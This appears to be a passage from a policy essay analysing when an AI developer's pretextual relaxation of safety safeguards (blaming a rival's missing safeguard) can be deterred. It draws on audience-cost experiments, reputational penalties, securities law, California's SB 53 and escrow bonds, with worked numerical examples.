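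Staff are better placed than outsiders to expose a pretext. In the example, A's engineers have good reason to think that B reviews suspicious accounts. If one of them revealed an email in which they told managers this before the announcement, it would be much more damaging than anything an outsider could find by testing B's model. But staff may keep quiet because they own shares in A, owe it confidentiality or want to keep their jobs.

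B knows whether it has the safeguard and has a strong interest in contradicting A. But B would probably deny A's accusation even if it were true, so others have little reason to believe the denial without evidence. Developer C may know enough to doubt A's claim but still keep quiet, because C can use a relaxation by A to justify its own.

Punishing A can also slow down the competitor that does it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes a simulated race in which developers can agree beforehand to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other can slow it down, but only by slowing itself down too. An outside institution, such as the European Union, can impose the penalty instead. Such an institution is a more promising enforcer in A's case because it isn't in the race and so can't fall behind by acting.

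In that simulation, developers that refuse to commit never face punishment for acting unsafely. Audience costs likewise apply only to developers that have made promises, so they give a developer a reason to promise less as well as a reason to keep the promises it makes.

### When a pretext stops paying

Suppose that any declared relaxation costs A $100 million in criticism, counting lost customers and staff who resign. If outsiders later expose the invocation as a pretext, A loses a further $2 billion, which could be lost future business or money that A put up in advance as a bond. An honest A that nobody wrongly accuses nets

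$600 million − $100 million = $500 million.

A pretextual A nets the same amount minus its expected loss from exposure. If *p* is the chance of exposure, its expected gain is

$500 million − *p* × $2 billion.

With a 10% chance of exposure, the pretext still gains $300 million on average, but with a 40% chance it loses $300 million. The break-even chance is $500 million ÷ $2 billion, or 25%, so the declaration deters a pretextual A only if the chance of exposure is above that.

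Unlike the fee, the $2 billion penalty separates the two cases, because an honest A can relax without expecting to pay it. An honest developer might even welcome such a penalty. Schelling gives the reason in a footnote. People who want to prove their income can show a tax return, which is better evidence because there are penalties for fraud. In the same way, A's statement about B is easier to believe if A would lose $2 billion for lying.

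### What the 25% depends on

The break-even chance is A's gain after criticism divided by the cost of exposure, and it is quite sensitive to the numbers:

| Change to the example | Honest A's net gain | Chance of exposure needed to deter a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 25% |
| Relaxing is worth $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion | 55% |
| Criticism costs $300 million | $300 million | 15% |
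| Exposure costs $1 billion | $500 million | 50% |
| Exposure costs $500 million | $500 million | 100% |
| Exposure comes on day 30 and forces A to restore the safeguard | $500 million | About 20% |

Patell and Guest worry about the case in the second row. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may look small after AI has made its owner much richer or more powerful. If relaxing a safeguard helped A win the market for the next generation of models, it might be worth far more than 120 days of extra sales, and $2 billion might not be enough to deter A.

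They also point out that a government's intentions can change when the people in charge do, and companies have this problem too. The managers who invoke the clause may expect to leave before anyone finds out. If they care about only half of the company's $2 billion loss, they will act as though exposure costs $1 billion, and the chance of exposure will have to reach 50% to deter them.

The most important assumption, however, is that outsiders can tell a pretext from an honest invocation. So far, an honest A has faced no risk of the $2 billion penalty, but outsiders could wrongly condemn it. B might hurriedly add a safeguard after A's announcement and claim that it was there all along, or A might have made an honest mistake that looks like a lie. If the chance of wrongful condemnation is 5%, an honest A expects to lose $100 million to the penalty and nets $400 million. If the chance is 30%,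 it expects to lose $600 million and will keep its safeguard even though its claim is true.

A bigger penalty can make up for a low chance of exposure only if outsiders are reasonably accurate. Suppose they would expose 40% of pretexts and wrongly condemn 5% of honest developers. Then any penalty between $1.25 billion and $10 billion would stop the pretexts and still leave honest relaxation profitable. This range is wide, so a regulator could estimate the right penalty very badly and still choose one that works.

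If outsiders expose 20% of pretexts but wrongly condemn 15% of honest developers, the range shrinks to between $2.5 billion and about $3.3 billion. If the two rates are equal, there is no range, and the $2 billion becomes another flat fee. So the gap between the two rates matters more than the exact size of the penalty.

An exposure rate high enough to deter pretexts may also be hard to maintain. Suppose the rate is 40% and no developer declares on a pretext. Journalists and researchers who investigate declarations will then find only honest ones, and may reasonably spend their time on something else. Once the chance of exposure drops below 25%, developers can gain from using pretexts again. This is a reason to make checking someone's standing job rather than rely on whoever happens to be interested.

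A bare declaration raises the exposure rate very little, though it does alert investigators that there is something to look into. A might say only "we have adjusted our biological safeguards", which would probably satisfy OpenAI's clause. But it would then have made no claim about B that anyone could disprove, so it would face the $100 million in criticism and almost no risk of losing the $2 billion.

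## Whether audiences punish broken public commitments: experiments and history

The $100 million that Developer A loses to criticism in the example is an assumption. The closest real evidence concerns presidents and prime ministers who threaten to use force. In survey experiments, people usually punish a leader who goes back on a public statement, but they are much more forgiving if the leader has a good reason. Historians have had trouble finding leaders who were punished this way in real crises.

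### The penalty for an empty threat

Real crises are hard to learn from because leaders choose which threats to make. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by describing an invented crisis to Americans in a survey. In the crisis, one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops if the attack continues, but sends none when it does. The United States stays out in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the threat and its abandonment.

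*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which built on Tomz's experiment, reports that the president lost 16 percentage points for making an empty threat, and that 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president "saying one thing and doing another". Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, as well as the American interests at stake. He found a penalty across a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

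People might dislike a president who makes an empty threat both for threatening war and for failing to follow through. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the penalty for making the threat a "belligerence cost" and ran an experiment to separate it from the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose 50% of people approve of a president who stays out, 44% approve of one who makes a threat, and 34% approve of one who makes a threat and drops it. The total penalty for the empty threat is 16 points, but 6 of those are for the threat itself. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also argues that the earlier surveys combined separate reasons for disapproval.

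The same confusion could arise with A, because people who are angry when it drops its safeguard may be angry about the broken promise, or they may just want AI companies to have safeguards. If they mostly want safeguards, they should be about as angry with a developer that never promised one. That would weaken a developer's incentive to promise less, because promising nothing wouldn't spare it the criticism.

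### Breaking a promise of restraint

Levy and colleagues also tested a promise of restraint, which is closer to A's promise than a threat is. In this version, the president says the United States will stay out of the war and then sends troops. Between June and August 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of the story.

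| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given | Respondents | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | None needed | 369 | 51% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | None | 372 | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | New information | 370 | 51% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | None needed | 365 | 53% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent nobody | None | 372 | 29% |
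| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent nobody | New information | 378 | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compare approval of presidents who took the same action after making different commitments. Presidents who sent troops after promising to stay out had 41% approval, compared with 53% for those who had threatened to send them. Breaking the promise therefore lowered approval by 12 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 19). Failing to carry out a threat to send troops lowered it by 22 points.

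Once a leader has made a promise, the more useful comparison is between keeping it and breaking it, a gap of 10 points (51% against 41%). For a threat, the gap between carrying it out and dropping it is 24 points. If companies' audiences react similarly, A's promise to keep a safeguard would restrain A less than we might expect from the research on threats.

Levy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the milder reaction. One is that people supply the excuse themselves. Among respondents who had heard no reason for the change, those told that the president had sent troops were 8 points more likely to think the president had acted on new information than those told that the president had dropped a threat. The other is that people may have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". The second explanation fits safety frameworks quite well, since the companies that write them say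 they will revise them.

The respondents were disproportionately young and male. About 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of US adults, and 58% were men. The results were similar within subgroups, so this probably isn't a serious problem. A bigger concern is that *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a later replication, concluded that the literature may overstate the importance of inconsistency, or that the effect may depend on the period and the context. It would be unwise to rely on the exact size of either penalty.

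### What a good excuse does

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that people go easier on a president who drops a threat because of new information. Levy and colleagues report that 39% of respondents in that experiment approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down, citing new information, while 33% approved of one who never got involved. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the excuse made the president more popular, but there was no sign of a remaining penalty for backing down.

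The effect was even larger when Levy and colleagues repeated the test. An excuse raised approval of the president who dropped a threat from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than approval of a president who stayed out from the beginning. It helped the president who broke a promise of restraint less, raising approval from 41% to 51%, but that was the same approval the president got for keeping the promise.

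This is a problem for a duty to give reasons, because A's clause gives A an excuse. If "we have learned that B has no comparable safeguard" works as well for a company as new information does for a president, it could remove the $100 million fee in the example. A would then gain $600 million instead of $500 million from a pretext that was not exposed, and the chance of exposure needed to deter A would rise from 25% to 30%. If criticism would have cost A $300 million, the excuse would double the required chance from 15% to 30%.

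The excuse in these experiments was unusually good, however. Respondents read that the president had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with the new course. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the new information slightly more than the experts' agreement. So a developer that cites new information might not need outside experts to back it up.

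More importantly, the survey presented the new information as a fact. Nobody in the story contradicted the president, and respondents had no way to investigate. In A's case, B would deny the accusation, and journalists could ask to see the evidence. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an excuse they have little reason to doubt. An honest developer with good evidence might get this response, but so might a dishonest one whose claims nobody checks.

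Justifying a retreat may also help with a sceptical audience. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, studied reactions to President Trump issuing threats and backing down, and found that a justification reduced the penalty even among people who doubted him. A's explanation might similarly help it somewhat with people who don't much trust AI companies.

People punish leaders for giving false information, at least when they find out. Maxey's *Limited Spin* reports three survey experiments on presidents who misled the public about military action. The presidents lost support even when the operation succeeded. This lends some support to the much larger penalty in the example, the $2 billion that A loses if outsiders expose a pretext, since it suggests that A couldn't count on forgiveness even if its relaxation turned out to be harmless.

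Giving reasons also makes a relaxation easier to forgive, so requiring them deters pretexts only if a false reason is likely enough to be exposed. If nobody can check the reasons, the requirement could easily reduce the public disapproval a developer faces for using a pretext.

### People who care about the policy

Some people care much more about what a leader does than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested this by telling only some respondents that a trade policy would break an international agreement. The information made little difference to people who already had strong views on trade, but those without strong views minded that the policy broke an agreement.

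This suggests that campaigners who want strict safeguards would object to A's relaxation whether or not A had promised anything, and that customers who find the safeguard annoying would welcome the change either way. The broken promise would matter most to people in between, but they are probably also the least likely to have read A's framework or to notice that it has changed.

Loyalty also affects how audiences react. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) reports two large survey experiments on representative samples, in which people's reaction to a crisis depended partly on the president's rhetoric and on cues from the political parties. Maxey also found that people don't punish all presidents equally for misinformation. AI companies don't have parties, but they do have admirers and critics, and a rival's accusation of bad faith may persuade mainly people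 who already disliked A.

Trager and Vavreck also point out that Tomz had shown an empty threat lowers a leader's approval, but hadn't compared this with the approval a leader would lose by going to war. A leader might accept the penalty because war would be even less popular. The $100 million fee in A's case has the same limitation.

### The search for audience costs in history

Historians and political scientists who looked for the effect in real crises have mostly found little support for it. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

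Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reached a similar conclusion for several reasons. Leaders dislike making threats that leave them no way out, so they tend to keep their statements vague. Publics care about their country's reputation, but this concern has little to do with whether a leader made an explicit threat. Publics also care more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that didn't want to fight punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Authoritarian governments that were threatened didn't seem to think about democratic audiences in the way the theory requires.

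The Syrian crisis of 2013 fits this account fairly well. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", but he didn't attack after the Syrian government used them outside Damascus that August. He asked Congress for approval and didn't get it. In Britain, David Cameron lost a vote in the House of Commons by 285 to 272, and François Hollande said that France wouldn't act alone. Critics attacked Obama's reversal for years. But polls at the time showed that more Americans opposed strikes than supported them, so many voters got the policy they wanted when he didn't carry out his threat.

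Unlike the American public in 2013, people who want AI companies to be careful would lose both the promise and the policy if A relaxed its safeguards, so they would have no reason to forgive A. A's customers are more like that public, because many of them would prefer the product that A had promised not to sell.

Statistical evidence on threats is also discouraging. Earlier studies seemed to confirm Fearon's view that democracies make more credible threats, but Downes and Sechser pointed out in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the datasets behind those studies contained few threats and didn't properly measure whether threats worked. Using a dataset designed for the purpose, they found that democracies' threats were no more successful than other states'.

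### Why a working penalty might be hard to see

Defenders of the theory answer some of this well by pointing out that leaders who expect severe punishment for an empty threat won't make one, so historians will never observe the punishment. In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) therefore expects audience costs to be largely invisible when they work.

Suppose 20 leaders consider bluffing. Fifteen have unforgiving voters, so they keep quiet. The other five have forgiving voters, so they bluff, back down and go unpunished. A historian who studied the five bluffs would conclude that voters don't punish empty threats, even though fear of punishment had prevented three-quarters of the possible bluffs. A declaration requirement would create the same selection problem, since the developers with the most to lose from announcing a relaxation would rarely announce one. This selection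 problem also limits what anyone can learn from reactions to AI developers' reversals.

This reply shows only that the historical record is compatible with audience costs. It is also hard to reconcile with Downes and Sechser's finding that opponents did not give in to democracies' threats more often. If fear of punishment had stopped most democratic bluffs, the threats that democracies did make should have been unusually sincere, and opponents should have given in more often. However, democracies may also make threats in harder disputes, which would hide the effect.

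To get around the problem, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) uses a formal model of how countries decide to start and abandon disputes, and estimates the hidden costs from the pattern of those disputes. It concludes that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start disputes, because being unable to back down helps it win them. It also finds that these costs discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and that on balance the world would be more peaceful if audience costs were higher. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right, so they are less direct evidence than an experiment.

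The experiments and the historical work are largely compatible. The experiments show that survey respondents disapprove of an inconsistent leader when they are told about the inconsistency and asked for an opinion. The history suggests that this disapproval is often too weak, or too mixed with views about the policy, to determine what governments do.

### From voters to a company's audiences

Some differences between presidents and AI developers make the penalty look weaker for A. The survey told everyone in the experiments about the promise and the reversal. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs need a free press, since the public otherwise cannot reliably find out how a leader's foreign policy went. Newspapers cover a president's threat of war far more heavily than a change to a company's misuse filter.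 If 20% of A's customers heard about the relaxation and their approval fell by 10 points, approval among all customers would fall by 2 points.

Survey respondents can also express disapproval of someone without giving anything up, whereas a business that has built its software around A's model would have to spend time and money to leave. On the other hand, voters usually have to wait for an election to replace a president, while a customer who dislikes A's decision can cancel the same day. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, and an approval rating can't be converted into lost revenue without knowing that.

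A's most important audiences may be the engineers, officials and large customers who follow safety frameworks closely, rather than the general public. Tomz found that the penalty was especially large among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy. If the same is true of AI, these close followers might react more strongly than a survey of ordinary users would suggest. But this is a guess, because these experiments surveyed the public rather than a company's employees or investors.

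Most of the experiments also test a complete reversal. *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) points out that real leaders often settle for something in between, such as imposing sanctions after threatening war. An AI developer could similarly replace a strict filter with a weaker one, and people may find it harder to say whether that breaks the promise.

No published survey experiment appears to test how people react when an AI developer breaks a safety pledge, or whether blaming a competitor softens the reaction. In marketing experiments on other kinds of company, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, found that consumers thought a company more hypocritical if it announced high standards and then broke them than if it behaved badly first and announced the standards afterwards. They did not measure whether consumers stopped buying from the company.

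## Reputation and money as bonds against false claims

If customers stop buying from a company they have caught in a lie, the company loses the profits it would have earned from them, so those profits act as a reputational bond against dishonesty. Most of the $2 billion that Developer A loses if exposed would have to come from this bond. Research on corporate wrongdoing suggests that such bonds are large when a company cheats its own customers or investors, and small when the victims are people it does no business with.

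### How trust becomes a deposit

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. In their model, customers can't check a product's quality before buying it. Managers care only about money, and they can make a quick profit by selling a shoddy product at the price of a good one. If they do, every customer hears about it and nobody pays it the higher price again.

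Even this harsh punishment doesn't guarantee honesty. If competition has pushed the price down to what a good product costs to make, a company earns nothing extra from future honest sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave and will always cheat. Customers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which the company keeps earning only while they trust it. The company then stays honest if its one-time gain from cheating is smaller than the present value of all the premiums it would lose. Similarly, Adam Smith observed two centuries earlier that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with gold.

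Suppose that trust earns A a premium of $200 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $200 million ÷ 0.10 = $2 billion today if it continues indefinitely. Klein and Leffler assume that customers always find out about cheating, but A might get away with it. With *p* again standing for the chance of exposure, A keeps its word when

one-time gain < *p* × (annual premium ÷ discount rate).

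With a gain of $500 million after criticism, this gives the same break-even chance of 25% as before.

The $2 billion loss also depends on customers never forgiving A. If they trusted it again after three years, A would lose just under $500 million, slightly less than it gained from the pretext, so even certain exposure wouldn't deter it. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the premium has to be higher when customers forget or don't talk to each other.

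They also point out that a company bears only part of the loss if buyers can't tell whose product they bought. AI developers face a similar problem, because people who hear that Developer A lied about Developer B may conclude that AI companies in general are dishonest. B and other developers would then bear some of the loss from A's lie.

A premium of $200 million a year would be modest for a large developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $200 million would be about 0.6% of its annual revenue. But this doesn't show that customers pay any premium for safety, and the best available evidence on that question comes from other industries.

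### Customers, investors and strangers

Researchers usually estimate reputational losses from share prices. They measure how far a company's market value falls when news of misconduct breaks, subtract fines and other legal costs, and treat the rest as business that investors expect the company to lose.

In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. According to a University of Washington account, companies accused of defrauding private parties lost an average of $60.8 million in market value. Legal costs accounted for about $3.3 million, or 5.5%, of that loss. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

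Companies that mislead their investors also suffer large losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, studied all 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. They estimated that the reputational loss was over 7.5 times all legal penalties combined. Some of this loss seems to come from customers. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), a summary of another study, reports that companies that commit fraud sell less afterwards and spend more on selling.

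Pollution is different, because the people it harms often aren't the people who buy the product. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties. In a summary of the study, the asset manager Mirova puts the reputational share of the loss at about 20%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

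These studies are difficult because news about misconduct often comes out over several years, with investigations, charges and lawsuits each moving the share price. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by using British cases in which regulators announced the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. They had 40 cases after removing those where the news had leaked or something else might have moved the price.

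In the 26 cases where a company had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, its shares fell by an average of 2.62% relative to the market. In the 14 cases where it had harmed third parties, its shares rose by 0.24%, which was not statistically significant. Fines were larger relative to company value in the third-party cases, so lighter fines don't explain the difference.

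Four of the third-party cases involved rules against money laundering, and they are a good comparison for A. A bank that doesn't stop criminals from using its accounts resembles a developer that doesn't stop terrorists from using its model, because in both cases the company's customers may be happy with the service while other people get hurt. Four cases are far too few to establish anything by themselves, but they fit the pattern in the pollution research.

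Catastrophic risks from AI also fall largely on people who aren't the developer's customers. On this evidence, A could lose very little business by dropping a safeguard that protects those people.

The sums depend heavily on how investors see the misconduct. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives an expected value for Anthropic of over $1 trillion. After deducting fines and compensation, Armour and colleagues put the average reputational loss at 2.31% of company value when the victims were customers or investors. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be about $23 billion, far more than the $2 billion in the example. The $23 billion is probably too high, since Armour and colleagues also found that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value. If investors saw A's lie as a wrong against third parties, the loss might be close to zero.

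### Why a lie might still cost A business

A developer that drops a safeguard on a pretext is also lying, and customers may care about the lie out of self-interest. A bank that sends its clients' records through A's model has to rely on A's word about who can read them and how long A keeps them. A lie about B would worry the bank even though the missing safeguard never put it in danger. The $200 million premium might therefore be a reward for honesty more than for safety.

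This is a good argument, and it is strongest for business customers who buy a lot from A and know what they are relying on. It is weaker for someone who pays a small monthly subscription for homework help.

A also competes for researchers. Those who joined because they believed A's safety promises may leave if they learn that their managers lied, and other companies would readily hire them. If 40 senior researchers left and each cost $10 million to replace, A would lose $400 million. But money can keep some people in their jobs, and a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has few employers to choose from.

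A government agency that uses A's model for sensitive work has to trust A's claims about security, and might cancel a large contract if it caught A lying. But some agencies may want a model with fewer restrictions, and those agencies would have mixed feelings about punishing A for removing a restriction.

Anthropic's filing to go public gives this argument some support. In it, Anthropic warns that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon and the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, among the other risks. But companies about to go public warn about nearly everything, so the warning is weak evidence that customers would leave. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing after it loosened its safety policy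 in February 2026, although nobody had caught it in a lie.

### Contracts and lawsuits

A's customers could write penalties for false claims into their contracts. A large buyer might insist that A guarantee its public statements about its safeguards are true, with a refund and a right to leave if they aren't. The buyer could enforce these terms even if other customers had forgiven A.

Going to court is expensive, though, and Klein and Leffler suggest that the threat of losing repeat business may be the cheapest way to make a company honour its guarantees. Buyers who would rather have the unrestricted model also have little reason to ask for this term. Governments are more promising buyers because they can use their contracts to protect third parties.

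Investors can also sue. Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for false statements about matters important to investors. This became more relevant to AI developers in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares. If A were listed and told investors that relaxing its safeguard was justified because B had no comparable one, an email in which A's engineers said the opposite could make a lawsuit very expensive for A.

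For example, if exposure cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, shareholders would lose $10 billion. If they recovered a tenth of this in court, A would pay $1 billion, more than the $600 million it earned by relaxing its safeguards.

But damages in these cases depend largely on how far the share price falls when the truth comes out. If investors don't expect A to lose business over the lie, the price may hardly move and there will be little to recover. Liability to investors therefore adds most to A's reputational bond when that bond is already large. The sums have also been fairly small. In the cases Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied, legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, which A would earn back in less than five days at $5 million a day.

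A careful company can also promise investors very little about safety. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic says in its filing that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, and warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, argues that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor who has read such warnings would struggle to claim that a relaxation of safeguards surprised them. The warnings would protect the company less if it made a specific false claim about B.

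### Fines for false statements

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each false advertising violation. At the maximum, it would take 240,000 violations to reach $600 million. A company with millions of users might reach that number if a court counted each person who saw the claim as a separate violation. But A could argue that a post about B's safeguards explained its safety policy and was not an advertisement, and that customers who got the product they wanted suffered no harm.

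Senate Bill 53's duties to publish changes leave room for vague explanations, but the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a company carries out its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The legal definition of catastrophic risk, given in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, includes large-scale harm from expert-level help with making a biological weapon, so the law could cover statements about A's filter against requests for such help.

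It is less clear whether the ban covers a false statement about someone else's filter. If A's clause is part of the framework it publishes under the law, then "we have met the condition in our clause" is a claim about A's own compliance, and the ban should cover it if it is false. A would have a better defence if the clause were only in a separate voluntary document, as OpenAI's is, but a false claim that the relaxation wouldn't increase the risk from A's own model might still be illegal.

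The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about five hours of A's extra earnings. If A thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, one violation would reduce its expected profit from the pretext by $100,000. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was going through the legislature, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The original maximum would still have been only two days of A's extra earnings.

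The lawmakers also exempted statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This sensibly protects an honest developer that gets B wrong. It probably wouldn't protect A's managers in the example, who had good evidence about B's team of reviewers and chose to ignore it, but the attorney general would have to find that evidence.

These fines are smallest for harm to third parties, where the research suggests they need to be largest. Markets hardly punish companies for such harm, so Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much greater penalties for it than for wrongs against customers and investors.

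### A $3 billion bond

A regulator could make up the difference by requiring A to post a bond before it relaxes its safeguards. Without a notice period, A collects the full $600 million, or $500 million after the cost of criticism. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the pretext stops being profitable once A stands to lose $5 billion, because 10% of $5 billion is $500 million. A's reputation accounts for $2 billion of this, so the bond would have to be $3 billion.

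The required bond changes quickly with the chance of exposure. It is also larger if A's reputation turns out to be worth nothing, as the research on harm to third parties suggests it might be:

| Chance of exposure | Bond needed if A would also lose $2 billion in reputation | Bond needed if A would lose no reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $5 billion |
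| 20% | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 25% | None | $2 billion |
| 40% | None | $1.25 billion |

A might pay the money into an escrow account held by a neutral party. Independent judges would decide whether A had known, or hadn't cared, that its claim about B was false. A would lose the money if they found against it, and get it back if nobody proved a pretext within, say, two years. The money would need to stay in escrow for longer than the 120 days in which A earns its $600 million, because an incriminating email could take much longer to surface.

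The $3 billion figure assumes that A earns a fair return on the money while it is in the account. If it doesn't, the lost return is another flat fee that even an honest developer has to pay. A could instead pay a bank a fee to guarantee the bond, which might be cheaper.

Wrongful condemnation is a bigger concern with so much money at stake. If the judges wrongly condemned 10% of honest developers, an honest A's expected loss would cancel out its $500 million gain. B shouldn't receive the forfeited money, because it would then stand to gain $3 billion by making A look dishonest.

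Some developers could afford a bond of this size. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares. A small developer couldn't raise $3 billion, but it would also earn much less by relaxing its safeguards, so a regulator could set each bond according to what the developer stands to gain. That would be hard, because the regulator would have to rely partly on the developer's own sales forecasts, and a developer planning a pretext would have an incentive to understate them.

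Increasing the chance of exposure may be cheaper than requiring a bond. Raising it from 10% to 25% would deter A as much as the whole $3 billion bond, provided that A's reputation really is worth $2 billion. SB 53 could help even though its fines are tiny. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law allows whistleblowers to tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law. If A's false claim counts as a violation, an engineer who knows about B's reviewers could take the email to the attorney general.

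## How a duty to give reasons can expose a pretext

An engineer who knows about Developer B's reviewers can show that Developer A's announcement is false only if it makes a claim specific enough to disprove, such as "Developer B does not review accounts that ask about pathogens".

A duty to give reasons deters a pretext only if the reasons contain claims that people can check, someone does check them, and a false claim leaves the developer worse off than silence would. If a vague statement satisfies the rule, a dishonest developer will be vague and so avoid any penalty for lying. The vague statement may even help the developer, because people in experiments readily forgave leaders who offered an excuse that nobody disputed.

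In the running example, a pretext stops being worthwhile for A once the chance of exposure passes 25%. Suppose A has to make three false statements to support its pretext, and outsiders have a 10% chance of disproving each one. The chance that they disprove at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if A had made a single false statement. This assumes the chances are independent, which probably makes the 27% too high, because one leaked email might disprove all three statements. But a more detailed pretext still gives outsiders more to check.

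### What a useful justification would state

A rule could require A to cover these points:

| What A states | In the example | Can A know it? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rival system | The version of B's model, its release date and how people get access | Yes | Anyone |
| Which capability | B's model gives a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen | Partly, by testing the model | Independent testers with access to the model |
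| Which safeguard is missing | B has no filter, or no team that reviews accounts | Often for a filter, rarely for a team | B's staff, or a regulator that can demand B's records |
| How A looked, and what pointed the other way | A's tests and results, and what A's engineers believe about B's reviewers | Yes | A's staff, or anyone who can see A's records |
| How much risk the relaxation adds | An estimate compared with keeping the safeguard | Only roughly | Nobody directly |
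| What would reverse it | A restores the safeguard within five days of B proving that it reviews accounts | Yes, because A chooses the condition | Anyone, once B has acted |

The row on how A looked for evidence matters most for the kind of pretext in the example. A's managers can truthfully say that B's model answered dangerous requests, so that statement alone doesn't expose the pretext. If they also have to state that they know of no evidence that B reviews accounts, they must either disclose what their engineers think or publish a lie that their engineers can disprove.

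A developer with a framework like OpenAI's would already have written about half of this. Before deployment, OpenAI compiles an internal Safeguards Report on how a model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and what the report's limitations are. That covers A's side of the comparison but not B's, and OpenAI's duty to share information validating that it is still more protective than its rival would only partly fill that gap.

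The reversal condition can make a pretext unprofitable even if no one proves bad faith. If B already has reviewers, it might prove that on day 10, and A would have to restore its safeguard by day 15. A would have earned $75 million by then, less than the $100 million it lost to criticism. If A were honest, it would usually have longer, because B would have to build the safeguard before proving it had one. A developer with a pretext will therefore want a condition that B can't easily meet, so such a condition is a warning sign. The reversal condition works only if someone other than A decides whether B's proof is good enough.

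### Why "little added risk" is so hard to test

OpenAI's clause requires the company to assess that a relaxation doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders would struggle to show that the assessment was wrong, because risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledges. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from records of how often components fail, but AI developers that produce numbers often get them by asking experts, and two honest experts might disagree by a factor of ten.

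Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either, because A could double the risk and still almost certainly avoid a catastrophe in the first year. Suppose A's safeguard keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and dropping it raises the chance to 2 in 1,000. A would have a 99.8% chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe, compared with 99.9% if it had kept the safeguard.

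The claim also depends on what attackers would have done if A had kept its safeguard. The best evidence is A's own logs, which show who the filter blocked and what they wanted.

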